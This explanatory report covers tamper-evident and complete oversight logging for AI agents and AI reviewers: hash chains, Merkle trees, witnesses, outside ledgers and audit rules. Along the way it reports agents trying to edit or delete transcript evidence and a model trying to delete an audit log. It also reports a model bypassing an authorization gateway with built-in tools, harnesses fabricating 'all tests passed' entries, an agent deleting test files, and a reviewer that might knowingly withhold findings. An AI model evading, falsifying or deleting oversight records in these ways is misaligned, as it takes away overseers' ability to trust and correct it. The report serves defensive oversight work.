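Judges that filled in a structured evidence form did about as well as those that did not, so asking for evidence did no harm. Judges did worse when the frozen record replaced the source. Singh suggests that the notes leave out distinctions that the second call cannot recover. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the locked procedure also added a call and separated gathering evidence from deciding. The experiment also measured human preference between answers, which differs from whether an agent broke a rule.

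Annotations in an append-only record can't be changed, so the company has to avoid accidentally recreating the locked procedure. This could happen if a second model ranked cases for human attention and, to save money, read only the first reviewer's annotations. The second model should also receive the original entries. A fixed program can still use the reviewer's list of counterevidence to hold a case, because that can only make the verdict stricter.

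### Whether constrained generation makes answers worse

Several researchers have reported that forcing a model into a strict format harms its answers. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), the accuracy of a model reviewing its own reasoning fell from 50% to 38% when the software constrained the format. Under the constraint, 23 answers changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

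Nguyen and colleagues argue that the constraint itself is mostly not to blame. They prove that, for a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, constrained generation cannot make the correct answer less likely if that answer satisfies the schema. At each step, the software divides the probability of the next correct token by Z, which is at most 1. Over a whole answer of T tokens, the probability P of the correct answer becomes

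P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P.

The condition matters for the list of findings. If the schema offered only "alarm" and "no_finding", a reviewer that noticed the agent had merely moved the file would have no correct option, and the software would force it to choose a wrong one. The types "rule_error" and "comment" cover such cases.

The proof doesn't cover how a format affects reasoning, so Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 open models on mathematics and letter puzzles. Models often did worse when they had to reason inside a JSON field than when they reasoned freely. But when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same, adding the constraint generally left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Limiting the answer to possible values, such as exactly four letters, helped most reliably, with gains of up to 17.4%.

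The company could use the same idea by listing the case's entry numbers in the schema. The reviewer could then no longer cite entry 7 in a case with three entries. It might still cite the wrong one of the three, so the quotation check would still be necessary.

Letting the model write in free text first avoids much of the remaining loss in accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has a model write an unconstrained draft and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view. On school mathematics problems, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for one very small model and from 49.4% to 73.9% for another. A reviewer could work the same way if the original entries also stay in view for the second step.

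Frontier models may gain much less, since all of these gains come from small models on puzzles with one right answer. A company can test whether the constraint helps by having people label a few dozen of its own cases and running the reviewer on them with and without it. The prompt should be otherwise identical in both runs, or the company will not know whether the constraint or the prompt caused any difference.

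## Making later changes to the record detectable

The verdict function, the author labels and the checks on a model's output all rely on entries staying unchanged after the storage program files them. A company can remove the permissions needed to change an entry. It can also store hashes that reveal a change if someone makes one anyway.

Agents sometimes try to change records. In the Hugging Face incident, METR's investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Brömme (2026) concludes in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* that evidence about agents should not depend only on records those agents can influence.

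### Taking away the permission to change entries

Databases treat reading, adding, changing and deleting as separate permissions. If the company keeps its record in a PostgreSQL table called "entries", an administrator can give the reviewer's account only the first two:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON entries TO reviewer;
GRANT INSERT (case_id, content) ON entries TO reviewer;
```

The reviewer can then read the table and add rows, but the database rejects any change or deletion. The second line lets the reviewer fill in only the case and the content, and the database sets the author and time.

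Database administrators can still change anything, so the company can copy each entry to write-once storage, where files can't be overwritten or deleted before a set date. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system for recording agents' runs that can use such storage from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. On Amazon's service, someone can still upload a newer version under the same name, so a program that fetches only the latest version would miss the locked original.

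Write-once storage also requires trust in whoever runs it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, wanted a log that people could check without trusting its operator. In their slides, they object that the security of "write only" appliances depends on the appliances working correctly.

The reviewer can send its annotation to a writing service, so it does not need a database account. The service is a version of the storage program that runs on another machine and signs each entry it stores. It holds the signing key and the database password, so a dishonest or deceived reviewer has no credentials for changing the record.

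Kodathala (2026) tested a similar arrangement in *aiAuthZ*. The aiAuthZ gateway allows or blocks an agent's tool calls, and it keeps its log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. In a live test, the gateway blocked a model's attempt to delete the audit log.

The arrangement fails if a reviewer can reach the record without going through the writing service. When Kodathala left the built-in command-line, file and web tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A reviewer with command-line access to the machine that stores the record could bypass the writing service in the same way.

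### A chain of three entries

Outsiders cannot see whether the company set its permissions correctly, or whether an administrator got around them. A hash chain gives them something to check. Let eᵢ be entry i and hᵢ the hash stored with it. Then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on all the entries before it. This is the chain for the first three entries in the refund case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

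| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent deleted test_refunds.py | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | "I can't find a replacement for them." | 7a1c | e94b |
| 3 | "The deletion was requested in the task." | e94b | 30d2 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "I found a replacement for them." Whether a verifier finds a mismatch depends on how much of the chain that person also rewrites.

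| What the person changes | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Text of entry 2 | Entry 2 now hashes to 58f0, but its stored hash is e94b |
| Text and hash of entry 2 | Entry 3 still gives e94b as the previous hash |
| Text and hash of entry 2, and both hashes of entry 3 | No mismatch, but the latest hash is c6a7 instead of 30d2 |

Anyone who controls the whole hash chain can change an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on, which takes a computer only seconds for a million entries. If the service that writes the record signs each hash, an intruder would also need the service's key, but a dishonest administrator of the service might already have it.

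Deleting the newest entries is easier still, because no later entry refers to them. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected nine of each, but missed both changes to the last event.

### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

The rebuilt chain ends in c6a7. If an outside auditor received 30d2 at 15:00, the auditor can later ask for the chain, recompute it and see that it no longer leads to 30d2. Giving a hash to an outside party in this way is called anchoring, and a single hash commits the company to every entry up to that point.

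Entries added after the latest anchor can still be changed without detection. If the company sends a hash every hour, the 15:00 hash covers entries 1 to 3. Someone who takes over the system at 15:45 could rewrite the reviewer's 15:10 proposal and the team lead's 15:30 decision before the next hash goes out. When a hash doesn't match, the auditor learns only that something changed, and recovering the original sentence requires a copy that the intruder could not reach.

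The outside party could be an auditor, a customer or a timestamping service. Brömme notes that an append-only log inside the operator's trust domain may reveal tampering but still requires everyone to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and publish one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. With 100 events in each batch, they estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, that leaves a 100-second window in which events could be changed before their hash is published.

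Most companies do not need a blockchain to detect later changes to a record. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and think a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when both sides already accept it. They recommend a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. They did not test the alternatives, so their results do not show how much a blockchain adds.

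### Checking one entry with a Merkle tree

With a hash chain, an auditor checking entry 2 against an anchored hash has to work through every entry between them. This is slow for a long record and may require showing the auditor entries from unrelated cases. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by hashing entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashing pairs of the results until only one hash, the root, remains.

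```
            root
          /      \
         p        q
        / \      / \
       a   b    c   d
       |   |    |   |
      e1  e2   e3  e4
```

Here a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), p = H(a ‖ b), and so on up to root = H(p ‖ q). Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to know whether entry 2 is in the record. The company sends the entry together with a and q. The auditor then

1. hashes the entry to get b,
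2. hashes a and b together to get p,
3. hashes p and q together and compares the result with the root.

The two hashes a and q form an inclusion proof. If the company had changed a word of entry 2, b would be different and so would the final result. The auditor never sees entries 1, 3 and 4.

Each doubling of the record adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 80 million entries needs a proof of about 27 hashes, since log₂(80,000,000) ≈ 26.3. At 32 bytes each, 27 hashes take up 864 bytes.

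Crosby and Wallach report a 3 KB proof for a log of this size, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain, which is more than 250,000 times larger. The 3 KB proof comes from a working prototype, while the 864 bytes are a theoretical minimum that counts only the hashes. Their log also returns the event itself, which may account for part of the difference.

The auditor can also use a consistency proof to check, without receiving the entries, that today's record still contains everything in last month's. Suppose the log has grown from four entries to eight, and let s be the hash that summarises entries 5 to 8. The company sends s, and the auditor, who kept the old root, computes H(old root ‖ s) and checks that it equals the new root. If someone has changed entry 2 in the meantime, the two values won't match.

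The proof is longer when the sizes are not powers of two. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a guide to building such logs, gives an example in which a log grows from 7 entries to 13 and the proof needs six hashes. The number of hashes still grows only with the logarithm of the log's size.

A hash chain is enough for a company with a few hundred entries. A Merkle tree is worth using when the record is long, or when the company wants to show an outsider a single entry and keep the others private.

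### Two histories and how witnesses expose them

A dishonest operator can also keep two complete records. The auditor receives one in which the engineer could not find a replacement, and the release manager receives one in which the engineer found one. Each record has its own root and all its inclusion proofs are valid, so checking either record alone reveals nothing wrong.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether splits could be detected by dividing a log into two histories at ten different points. A hash chain and Merkle tree revealed none of the splits, but comparing the second history with anchored roots revealed all ten.

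Readers can expose a split by comparing the roots they have received. The operator also has to keep up the deception indefinitely. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, a reader who demands a consistency proof with each update will accept only later versions that contain the false entry. If the manager and the auditor then compared roots just once, even a year later, they would discover the split.

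Witnesses make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent party that stores the last root it signed. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses see only hashes, not the entries.

The protection witnesses give depends on how many signatures readers require. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. If two conflicting roots both reach k, at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. Readers are safe as long as fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. With five witnesses and four required signatures, 2k − n = 3, so the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. If readers required only two signatures, 2k − n would be negative, and the operator could get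 each root signed by a different pair of honest witnesses.

Independence matters as much as the number. Five witness programs that the same company runs in the same cloud account are effectively one witness.

### From timestamps to Certificate Transparency

These methods are older than AI agents. In the early 1990s, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta used hashes to link timestamps on digital documents, which made the documents hard to backdate. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied hash chains to logs on computers that an attacker might later take over. Their method protects entries written before the attack, but an attacker who takes over the computer completely can write anything in new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for agents.

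Crosby and Wallach dropped the assumption that the log's operator starts out honest. Their model relies instead on auditors who keep demanding proofs. At least one auditor must be incorruptible, and a log that nobody audits gives no protection.

Certificate Transparency brought Merkle-tree logs into everyday use. Its 2013 specification covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A browser can check that a certificate appears in a public log, and a website's owner can search the logs for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name. The specification describes the risk that an operator might show different histories to different readers, but leaves the method of comparing them for later work. Seyedkazemi Ardebili addresses this problem in NovaFabric with witness signatures, using a protocol by Ewa Syta and colleagues.

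### Four logging systems for agents

Several 2026 systems apply these methods to agents. aiAuthZ keeps a hash chain of its decisions, and the operator can store the latest hash elsewhere. Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and blockchain anchoring. NovaFabric signs a record of each complete run, adds an outside timestamp and enters it in a Merkle-tree log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which keeps a Merkle-tree log of what agents do on a person's own computer.

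| System | Measured cost | Where its protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | At most 0.03 ms per decision | An attacker who controls the gateway's machine |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 0.048 ms and 512 bytes per event | Events that never reach the recorder |
| NovaFabric | 76 KB per run | A key holder who signs a false record |
| PunkGo | 0.7 to 1.3 ms per action | Anyone with full control of the computer |

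The times are not directly comparable because Kodathala's figure covers the whole decision about a tool call, including the policy check, while Agent Flight Recorder's is the total time to record an event. Plain logging took 0.020 ms in the same test, so the full system added about 0.027 ms. About one event in a hundred took around 30 ms because the system signs each batch as it closes.

In the first tests, any slowdown from NovaFabric was too small to separate from ordinary variation, and the median recorded run was 1.8% faster than the unrecorded one. In a follow-up study on a dedicated machine, NovaFabric added a fixed delay of about 4.6 seconds per process. That delay hardly matters for an agent that works for hours, but it could double the time of a short review.

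The other three are fast enough to seal oversight records. Model calls in Kodathala's tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds, hundreds of times longer than even PunkGo's logging. PunkGo can record about 400 actions per second, far more than a reviewer could comment on.

There is less evidence that they detect tampering. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried three kinds of tampering (changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp), and NovaFabric rejected all three. Zhang changed one of five events directly in PunkGo's database, and the inclusion proof failed as it should. These tests confirm that the mathematics works in the software, but they provide little evidence of how the systems would hold up against an attacker who targets the keys or the machine.

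The four systems also have stated limits on their scope. aiAuthZ is not designed to detect whether someone has deceived the model. Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. NovaFabric does not capture a model's internal reasoning or certify that a company complies with the law. PunkGo does not run or confine the agents.

Zhang's limit is the most important one for a company's record. PunkGo protects the log from the agents, but someone with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. This limit is reasonable for people who want to check on their own agents. But a company that wants to convince an outsider needs an anchor or witnesses, because the outsider has to consider that the company itself changed the log.

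aiAuthZ has a related weakness in its signatures. Each user shares a secret key with the gateway, which is fast, but Kodathala acknowledges that the gateway could use the key to produce a valid signature itself. In the refund case, the team lead's 15:30 dismissal would then convince the company but not an auditor who distrusts the company. The lead should instead sign with a private key that the writing service never holds.

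### Erasing private text without breaking the chain

Suppose the engineer's note included a customer's name and phone number, and the customer asked the company to erase them. In the simple chain above, removing the text would change the hash of entry 2 and break every later link.

aiAuthZ avoids this by putting a hash of the content into the chain instead of the content itself. For entry i with text tᵢ and other details mᵢ, such as the decision, the calculation is roughly

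hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ ‖ H(tᵢ)).

aiAuthZ stores the encrypted text in a separate column. To erase the text, it clears that column, keeps H(tᵢ) and adds an entry recording the erasure. A verifier can still recompute every link and confirm that the original entry existed and what the decision was, but the text itself is gone.

The remaining hash can still reveal the erased text if that text was short. If an entry contained only a phone number, someone could hash every possible number until one produced the same hash. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the text before hashing it and erase that value along with the text.

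Backups are a bigger problem. aiAuthZ calls its method "crypto-erasure", which usually means destroying the key to encrypted data, but it clears the encrypted text and keeps the key, because a single master key covers everything. An old backup would still contain the encrypted phone number, and the gateway could decrypt it. If each entry had its own key, destroying that key would make every copy of the entry unreadable. Zhang proposes this for PunkGo as future work, with the tree built from the encrypted text so that the proofs still work after the key is destroyed.

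Deleting an event's key is effective only if nobody can recreate it. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from a batch key, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require the operator to destroy or replace the batch key too. By the same logic, the operator would also have to destroy the master secret that produces the batch keys, or it could derive them again. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether such erasure satisfies European data-protection law, which depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining details reveal.

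Someone could also use erasure to get rid of inconvenient evidence, for example by removing the engineer's objection on the grounds that it contained a phone number. The reviewer should have no power to erase, and a person should sign each erasure and give a reason. The company should also keep flags and dismissals outside the erasable text, so that removing a phone number cannot change the verdict.

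Automatic redaction needs care for the same reason. NovaFabric scans its records for passwords and access keys. In one test it removed all 14 kinds of planted credential, but also three of nine harmless items, including the identifier of a code change and a file's hash. Both are long, random-looking strings, like access keys. After Seyedkazemi Ardebili fixed the rules, the scanner left the harmless items in place. Oversight records are full of such strings, so a company should test its scanner on them before letting it delete anything.

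### What a verified log proves

Suppose the auditor checks the refund case a year later and finds that every link in the chain is correct, the 15:00 hash matches, and the witnesses' signatures are valid. The auditor can conclude that entries 1 to 3 existed in this form by 15:00 and that nobody has changed them since.

The proof covers only changes made after a record is sealed. Brömme points out that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute, and every later check would pass. PunkGo has a simpler version of this limit. The agent that runs a command also reports the result, and PunkGo checks only that the report has the right form.

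A verified log, like a valid signature on a single entry, proves that the entries have not changed since the company sealed them, but not that they are true.

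## Finding what was never recorded

Hash chains and witnesses protect only the entries that reach the record. Suppose the agent in the refund case also deleted test_access.py from a folder that the file-watching program does not cover. No program would write an entry about the deletion, and every hash would still match. The record would have integrity, because nobody changed its entries, but not completeness, because an event that belongs in it is missing.

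Financial auditors look for missing events by starting with records from outside the company. They might ask a bank for its list of payments, then look for each payment in the company's accounts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this method to agents and works out when records can settle a claim about what an agent did.

### One claim about emails and three possible findings

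Zhao's example is an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this until the firm specifies four things:

1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed, which the auditor must be able to get from named writers
4. the rule for reaching a finding

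The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must include the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim covers March. Three separate systems write the records. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs approvals, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

The claim is contradicted if the records establish at least one violation. It is supported if they include every email in scope and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

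| Email | What the records contain | Finding for this email |
|---|---|---|
| First | All three logs agree on the recipient and the file, and a person approved it before delivery | Complied |
| Second | The user confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval | Violated the policy |
| Third | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
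| Fourth | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log and the server's log contain nothing about it | Undecidable |

The second email contradicts the claim for the whole month, however many others complied, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and the policy requires an approval from the server. The third email might have had an approval in the lost log, so reporting it as a violation would be a mistake.

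The agent's log passes its signature and hash checks but is missing the fourth email. The agent may have sent that email by a route it does not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email would help determine which of these happened.

Even without the second email, an auditor could call the March claim supported only if the gateway log were complete and every delivery had a matching approval.

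### Why an agent's own log cannot support the claim

Zhao's model has two kinds of writer. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it in a log that the audited party cannot alter.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records it leaves. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

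Let R(w) be the records that the rule reads in world w. Suppose that R(w₁) = R(w₂), but the claim is true in w₁ and false in w₂. By Zhao's lemma, a sound rule must then return "undecidable" in both worlds. Because the rule reads the same records in both, it must return the same finding. "Supported" would be wrong in w₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in w₁, which leaves only "undecidable".

The coverage result follows. Suppose that any world could gain a violating action without any change to the independent records that the rule reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported":

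1. If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong.
2. If the claim is true, imagine a second world with one more action, which violates the policy and which the audited party leaves out of its log.
3. The claim is false in the second world, but the rule reads the same records in both. By the lemma, it must return "undecidable".

If only the agent's own log records its actions, the append-only rule can never reveal an action that the log left out. Signing the log, chaining its hashes or anchoring it with an outside party doesn't help, because the missing action was never in the data that the company signed.

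In the refund case, someone might claim that the agent deleted only one test file. The record looks the same whether or not the agent also deleted test_access.py. To rule out a second deletion, the company needs a component that adds every deletion to the record. The service that hosts its code could do this by comparing the full list of files before and after each change.

The model optimistically assumes that the audited party never invents actions. It also gives only necessary conditions, since an independent log is of limited use if the agent can bypass it, as happened in Kodathala's tests. Zhao has not tested the method on real agents, but the proofs do not depend on that.

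### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's logging rule doesn't specify who must write which record, so a system whose agent keeps the only log could perhaps comply and still leave most claims about that agent undecidable. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the article adds minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

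The article does not apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Most systems already in use by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A coding agent would probably not count as high-risk at all, so the company in the refund case has to choose its own writers.

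### Sixteen frameworks with only one writer

Agents run inside a harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The harness usually writes the record too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the software itself wrote it, and the other thirteen had nothing close to a checkable record.

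Models did the audit by reading source code and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A model from a second vendor also found no framework that qualified. People checked some of the audit's other results but not this one. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

To test a harness's own hash chain, Dai and colleagues added one to the coding tool Aider and then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, which stated that all the tests had passed after the change. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever Aider wrote.

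Records can also lose content without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for one call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. It also drops calls that contain an argument it does not accept. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 runs. This is probably careless design, but an auditor reading one of those records could not tell that anything was missing.

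Most records have no such gaps. The researchers found 33 out of 365 unaltered records that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record from its content. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran fourteen coding tasks twice on each of five harnesses, for 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark of software bugs. Three models then read the records and answered questions about each run, quoting their evidence.

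With the records, the models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% with only the final code.

The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. A fixed program looked up the source of each quotation, and the models also labelled their own quotations.

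In another test, the researchers removed, changed or invented one message in each of 115 records. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and judged whether someone had altered it. Twenty people did the same task, with three reading each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
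|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even by this lenient standard. Most tool output reached the record through the harness, so a false harness could have changed it. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written.

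Gemini found the most alterations but also flagged two in five unaltered records. The researchers had refined the alterations until Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably tell which of two side-by-side copies was altered, so cruder tampering would be easier to spot.

Missing messages were especially hard to detect. DeepSeek flagged records with a message removed about as often as unaltered records (22% versus 20%). This would be expected if the remaining messages still formed a sensible account.

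The wording of the question also mattered for the sentence Aider invented. When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 whether the record was faithful, it objected to the sentence in all 14 runs. When they asked only what had happened, it quoted the sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. A company should therefore ask its reviewer explicitly whether the record is reliable, although this will not help much with omissions.

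### Comparing two accounts in both directions

A harness has to call the model and run programs or change files to do its work. Dai and colleagues record both kinds of activity independently of the harness. One component logs every request to the model and every reply, and another logs the processes that start and the files that change. The resulting ledger sits outside the harness, which cannot write to it.

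A fixed program then splits the ledger and the harness's record into individual messages and compares them. If L is the set of messages in the ledger and R the set in the record, the comparison looks for two kinds of mismatch:

- L \ R, the messages in the ledger but not in the record, which are omissions
- R \ L, the messages in the record but not in the ledger, which are fabrications or rewrites

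Auditors need both directions. Looking up each recorded message in the ledger would never reveal one that the harness left out. In an extended version of the refund case, the comparison might give these results:

| Outside ledger | Agent's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete test_refunds.py" | "Delete test_refunds.py" | Match |
| "Delete test_access.py" | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | "I checked with the payments team." | Fabrication |
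| "3 tests failed" | "3 tests passed" | Rewrite |

Each record format needs a short rule for splitting records into messages, plus exemptions for text the harness legitimately adds. Without the exemptions, the comparison would report many harmless differences.

The two checks found all 28 of Aider's false records. For the strictest test, the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. The checks exposed 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for fabrications and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

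The researchers ruled out the possibility that the check had no false alarms only because it never flagged anything. They compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different run, and the check flagged every one.

Results were less clean when the researchers added exemptions later. On 115 records from runs with DeepSeek, the checks found 109 alterations. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the checks also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. Adding exemptions after reading the records cut these false alarms to 1. A company setting up its own comparison should expect many false alarms at first, and should test the final rules on records it did not use to write them.

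The ledger did not help models in the way it helped a program. Adding it to the record changed the models' success at naming the fault by two points or less on the main runs. The researchers did not ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so models might do better at that.

### What the second writer misses

Matching messages shows whether they were sent, but not whether they are true. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it changed a failing test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it. The false result also appeared in the ledger, because the harness had sent it to the model. But the other half of the ledger contained exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, and a nonzero code usually means failure. In all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, the exit code contradicted the reported pass.

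The ledger also lacks the text of the last tool output in a run. It has only the exit code, because that output never goes back to the model. The reverse check ignores user prompts, because the harness writes them and no outside party confirms them.

An attacker who knows the rules can pass off a false message by reusing genuine text. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it add one false message to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that repeated a real sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. For example, "All tests pass" may have been true early in a run and false after a later change, but the ledger still contains it. A stricter rule, which in most cases let each ledger message match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

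**The method depends on the honesty of the operator, the party that runs the ledger.** Whoever owns the database can still rewrite it. In the refund case, the company would be its own operator, so a customer who distrusts the company has little reason to trust its ledger.

A copy that the operator cannot change reduces this problem. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. These copies also cover only the traffic with the model, so an operator could still falsify the list of files and processes, including the exit codes that exposed the false test results.

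The tests used short coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer runs might produce new kinds of mismatch. The storage requirement looks manageable. The ledger needs to be about 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, although the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because they kept every rewritten copy.

### Applying the second writer to the reviewer

The reviewer's annotations need the same treatment as the agent's record. The company can send all traffic to and from the reviewer through a separate component that logs exactly what the reviewer receives and returns. The reviewer should have no access to this log. A fixed program also keeps a list of the cases assigned for review, and every assigned case must end in an entry, even if it is only "no_finding".

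Suppose the company assigns 200 cases on Monday. The outside log contains 197 completed reviews, and the record contains 196 valid annotations, consisting of 12 alarms and 184 entries marked "no_finding". Three cases never got a review, and one answer never reached the record. That answer might have been an alarm, and the company can recover it from the outside log.

If the reviewer wrote entries only when it found something, the record would contain 12 alarms and no entries for the other 188 cases. A reader could not tell the four cases that had no valid review from those that were reviewed and raised no alarm.

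| What the program compares | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|
| Assigned cases and logged reviews | A case that the reviewer never received or never answered |
| Logged answers and annotations | An answer that someone lost, changed or invented |
| The case's entries and the material sent | A review based on only part of the record |

The last comparison matters because a "no_finding" result covers only what the reviewer received. If the software cut off a long log before the line about test_access.py, the reviewer could honestly find nothing. The program should record that review as incomplete and resend the case.

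Each review needs a deadline, or a skipped case will look as if it is still being reviewed. The company could allow an hour, after which a fixed program writes a rule entry recording that no review arrived. The case stays at review either way, so the reviewer cannot clear a case by ignoring it.

The list of assigned cases can be incomplete. If the file-watching program misses a deletion and never opens a case, the assignments, reviews and annotations will still agree. The company can compare its cases with the list of changes merged on its code-hosting service, which the file-watching program does not write. This comparison can find changes that have no case, but not problems the reviewer missed in changes it did review.

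A false "no_finding" passes all of these comparisons. Suppose the reviewer receives the deletion and the engineer's objection and still returns "no_finding". The assignment has an answer, the answer is in the record, and the material is complete. The verdict stays at "review" because a fixed rule flagged the deletion, but if no fixed rule had flagged the case, the verdict would be "clear".

Zhao's lemma shows why better logging does not solve this. Consider the claim that the reviewer reported every problem it noticed. The reviewer may have missed a problem, or it may have noticed the problem and deliberately kept quiet. If the logged messages are identical in both cases, no sound rule that uses only those messages can distinguish them.

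People can often determine whether there was a problem to find. The outside log contains the material the reviewer saw, so a person can reread a sample of the "no_finding" cases and judge them independently. The company should choose the sample after the reviews are finished, so that the reviewer cannot take more care with those cases.

The outside log will contain whatever private data the reviewer saw. Zhao recommends that second writers keep only the fields the decision rule needs and limit access and retention. That conflicts with keeping full text for rereading, so a company might delete the text of routine cases after sampling and keep only hashes.

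### Having a record and having enough of one

Even a record with no missing entries can lack the information needed to answer a particular question. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple checks confuse having every entry with having the needed information. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. Each case raises questions about an agent's decision, such as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy, and what operation took place.

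Only eight cases have sufficient evidence. In the rest, Solozobov removed or changed something, such as the approval, the policy or the identity of the person who acted. A check "overclaims" if it classifies one of these records as sufficient.

| Rule for calling a record sufficient | Cases it called sufficient | Overclaims, of 64 cases |
|---|---|---|
| There is a trace of the agent's run | 56 | 48 (75%) |
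| The record has a valid schema | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| There is a ledger, such as a signed or hash-chained log | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| The record has all four items on a checklist | 8 | 0 |
| The record passes a check specific to its format | 8 | 0 |

Calling every case sufficient would have overclaimed on 56 of the 64, so looking for a trace was only slightly better than not checking at all. The ledger was present in every case where the approval or the policy was missing, the records disagreed about who acted, or links between events were gone, and the ledger rule failed in all of them.

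The perfect scores of the last two rules are weak evidence of how they would perform on real records, because Solozobov built the cases from templates and deliberately made the weaker rules simple. The benchmark also cannot measure how often evidence is insufficient in practice. Solozobov warns that a complete checklist can still omit the policy or approval that a specific decision needs.

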